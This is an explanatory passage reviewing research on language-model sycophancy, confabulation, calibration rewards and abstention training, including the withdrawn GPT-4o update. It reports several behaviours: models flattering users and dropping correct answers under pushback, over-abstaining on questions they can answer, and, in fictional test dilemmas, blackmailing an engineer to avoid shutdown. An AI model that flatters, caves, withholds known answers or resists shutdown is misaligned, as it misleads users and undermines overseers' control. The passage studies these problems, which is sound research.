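Police record a witness's confidence immediately because later feedback can inflate it. The Association for Psychological Science notes that courts have often erred by relying on statements that witnesses made only at a hearing or trial. A chatbot could likewise give a confidence rating with its first answer and display both beside any later revision. Stevens and colleagues similarly recommend that reporting apps keep the original version of any answer a user changes and record the time of each version.

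Hu and Qu tested part of this safeguard on small open models by recording their confidence before challenging their answers. Initial confidence poorly predicted which correct answers would change. Users might still benefit from seeing that a model was 90% sure of a different answer before the challenge, but the experiments did not test this, so the case for showing it rests on an analogy with witnesses. Asking a model to rate its confidence first might also make it harder to sway, just as witnesses who thought about their confidence before receiving feedback were less affected by it.

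Neutral follow-up questions have more direct support. A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to check it without proposing another one. In Hu and Qu's experiments, models abandoned far fewer correct multiple-choice answers after such a request than after being given repeated wrong answers. But two of the models still abandoned about half of their correct answers when they had to answer in their own words. An open request for the evidence on both sides might do less harm than "Are you sure?", but the comparison with open questions in police interviews can't establish that.

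Unlike a witness, a language model can give a second answer unaffected by its first if the user asks again in a new conversation. The user has to repeat the original question without mentioning the disputed answer, which would influence the new one. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of answering twice is a version of this, and it removed some right answers as well as errors.

Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second copy of a model review the first copy's answer rather than answer the question independently. The reviewer could approve the answer or replace it with "I don't know". With the standard wording, this raised GPT-5's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 5% to 62% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 68% to 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate rose from 1% to 83%, while its accuracy fell from 61% to 38%.

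A second conversation with the same model is also less independent than a second witness. Both answers come from the same parameters, so a falsehood the model learned in training can appear in both. Consistency checks missed most of the errors in Hintsanen's test. Two fresh conversations that disagree give the user good reason to doubt both answers, but they can also agree on a wrong one.

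## Training that rewards guessing or agreement, and training that rewards restraint

A reward used in training changes a model's parameters, so it affects every later conversation, whereas an interviewer's demand for an answer ends with the interview. Kalai and colleagues proved that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Training based on people's preferences may also favour answers that agree with the user or sound sure. Developers can reward restraint instead, but the model may then withhold answers it knows.

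### Do people reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) not only asked chatbots "Are you sure?" but also studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model based on these comparisons correctly predicted the workers' choices for 71% of pairs not used to fit it.

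Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a worker chose, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored persuasive answers that agreed with the user above corrections without explanations 95% of the time. Corrections with explanations usually scored above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also tended to choose the corrections with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

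Users are often right, so a preference for answers that agree with them is not always a preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted agreement from sycophancy in HH-RLHF and two other datasets by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the chosen answer agreed with the claim more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

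| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people rewarded agreement more when the user was right. The pattern looks different in Chatbot Arena, perhaps because its voters are real users who judge answers to their own messages. Even well-founded preferences could teach a model to agree with invalid claims. If most user claims in a dataset are valid, the model may learn that agreement is rewarded whether or not the claim is valid.

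Developers also use language models as judges, and the judges' instructions can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for the values most likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, while values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

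### Reward models and confident wording

A reward model can favour confident wording whether or not the answer agrees with the user. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores from one reward model of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. Human raters showed a similar bias against hedging, but no preference for emphatic certainty. A plain statement is the safest style under such a reward, and confident confabulations usually take that form too.

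*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models by attaching different confidence levels to the same answer. The reward models gave the answer a higher score when its stated confidence was higher, even if people had rejected that answer.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to right and wrong answers. A good reward model that knows the subject should rank the four versions in this order:

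plain right answer ≥ hedged right answer ≥ hedged wrong answer ≥ plain wrong answer

All five reward models tested tended to score unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores therefore tends to reward it for sounding sure.

Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining the reward models. They found the direction in a reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it:

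new activations = old activations − (activations · p)p

The vector p has length 1 and points in the "hedging" direction, and the dot product measures how far the activations extend along it. After this correction, the reward models scored plain answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly. The method did not work well for sycophancy, which no single direction captured.

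### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

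OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' approval, which would not reveal a fault that users liked.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs ratings. The episode concerned flattery and emotional validation more than factual answers, so it is weak evidence about confabulation.

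### When in training does agreement appear?

If preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when developers start training models on them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, the developers trained the models to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained them on preferences between pairs of answers. Two of the models had a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

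The table gives the average score across the three models on each test.

| Test | After pretraining | After example answers | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers changed to wrong after objections | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreement with the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or uncritical advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the rise in agreement and flattery happened before preference training. That training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2 points during preference training and by 12 in the final stage, which rewarded checkable answers.

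Harmful flips, by contrast, became less common after the models learned from examples. The scores after pretraining are less reliable because a model at that stage often continues a text instead of replying to it, and the researchers had to filter out many incoherent responses.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. That is a fair reading of these three models, but it does not rule out human preferences as a cause. Example answers often come from older models (OpenAI says it uses answers written by "humans or existing models"), and a new model that imitates them could pick up habits the older ones learned from preferences. The three models also trained directly on pairs of answers, without the live user ratings that OpenAI blamed. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning, and some forms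 increased during it.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A right-or-wrong reward takes no account of how confident an answer is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted a penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer.

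| Answer | Stated confidence | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90% | 0 − 0.9² | −0.81 |
| Wrong | 30% | 0 − 0.3² | −0.09 |
| Right | 30% | 1 − 0.7² | 0.51 |
| Right | 90% | 1 − 0.1² | 0.99 |

A confident error therefore costs nine times as much as a hedged one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − (q² − 2pq + p)

which simplifies to 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The point for correctness therefore removes any advantage in giving deliberately wrong answers at 0% confidence.

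Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions. Each question came with paragraphs of text, but they had sometimes removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets of questions, on subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
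|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on 37% of the similar questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, as we would expect if it reported nearly 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration reward removed almost all of the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, unlike the calibration training that Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B.

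Part of the gain came from having the model write out its reasons for doubt before it stated its confidence as a number. When Damani and colleagues left out this step during testing, the calibration error on similar questions was 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Asking that model to write out its doubts reduced its error only to 0.34.

This reward does not train a model to abstain. Since p² is never negative, even a hopeless guess incurs no penalty if the model gives it a confidence of 0%. The reward makes confabulations less confident but not necessarily rarer, and it helps users only if an application shows them the model's stated confidence.

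### A reward for "I don't know"

OpenAI's released models show how much abstention can change while the number of right answers stays nearly the same. Kalai and colleagues give these results for SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older o4-mini. The models differ in many ways, so it is unclear from this comparison which part of training made the newer one more cautious.

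Developers can train for abstention directly by rewarding it less than a right answer but more than a wrong one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) moves open-rubric scoring from the test into training, with 0 points for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. The paper suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, so that answering raises the expected score only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which raises the threshold to 99%.

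*TIAR* (2026) objects that a fixed penalty of 1 always puts the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with the model's chance of success, from 1 on a question it always gets wrong to −1 on one it always gets right. But at a 50% chance, answering and abstaining both still earn 0 on average, so the threshold stays at 50%. The new reward mainly strengthens the incentive to answer above that threshold and to abstain below it.

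Rewards for abstention can also make a model stop trying to answer. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens under a common training method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model answers wrongly six times and abstains twice, and each error scores −1 while each abstention scores 0. The average is −0.75, so abstaining scores 0.75 above average and training makes it more likely. This happens on every question where the model has not yet found the right answer, including those it could have learned to answer.

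If the model then abstains in all eight attempts, every response earns 0, none is above average, and the scores no longer train it to attempt an answer. The title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) refers to this danger. *KARL* found that fixed rewards of this kind led to too much abstention early in training and then to a collapse that the model did not recover from. Right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

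The size of the reward matters too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, especially in larger models.

### Humility and steadiness

A model that readily says "I don't know" might also give in readily when a user objects. Wu, Li and colleagues found this combination in one model but not in two others (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, October 2026). They trained models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version of each model learned reactions written as if by someone who felt incapable, and another learned reactions to the same events as if by someone who felt capable.

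The researchers then gave the models factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an added option. The middle columns show the average probability that the models chose this option on questions that both versions had answered correctly without it.

| Model | "I don't know", incapable version | "I don't know", capable version | Extra answer changes after pushback in the incapable version |
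|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (three training runs) | 10–13% | 3–4% | 11 to 47 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 4% | about 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15% | 4% | about 0 |

The two versions had about the same knowledge, so the training had changed their willingness to answer. This over-abstention came from data that contained no such factual questions. Because the comparison is only between the two versions, some of the difference may come from the capable version becoming bolder.

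Only Llama both abstained more and changed its answers more often. Reactions that expressed worthlessness or being unlovable also made Llama change its answers more often, so the effect was not specific to a sense of incompetence. The near-zero differences in Qwen and Gemma could mean that the training did not affect how readily these models changed their answers, or that both versions of each model almost always kept or almost always changed their answers in this test.

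However, when the researchers told the models that their answers to mathematics problems were wrong, the incapable versions of all three, including Qwen and Gemma, were 9 to 14 points more likely to stop trying. Such a model may give up without adopting a new answer, as a witness who has lost confidence might.

These results give developers reason to test abstention and steadiness separately, as do the other training studies. Yang and colleagues' models flipped less often but agreed with opinions more. Fein and colleagues could correct the bias against hedging but not the bias towards sycophancy. Damani and colleagues' reward applies to a single answer, so it gives a model no practice in responding to an objection. A well-calibrated model would have a sound basis for deciding when to abstain and when to stand firm, but it would still have to use its confidence after a user disagrees.

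### Does restraint carry over to new situations?

Damani and colleagues' calibration training carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. Calibration error was 0.03 on questions like those in training and 0.21 on the other sets, where the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several conflicting answers.

Research on harmful behaviour suggests that training may carry over better when its examples include reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Claude models from taking unethical actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. The rate of unethical actions in the test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's reasons, the rate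 fell to about 3%.

Training on advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best training on test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%. The advice also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests, whereas training on test-like cases did not reduce bad behaviour on separate audits. A model trained on test-like cases can therefore score well on the original test and still behave badly elsewhere.

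In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow before giving them this kind of training. Two models that then received identical training could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

For confabulation, this suggests that thousands of "I don't know" examples may teach a model to abstain on similar questions without making it more careful elsewhere. Examples that explain why the evidence is insufficient might generalize better, but Kutasov and colleagues' main tests concerned harmful actions, not made-up answers.
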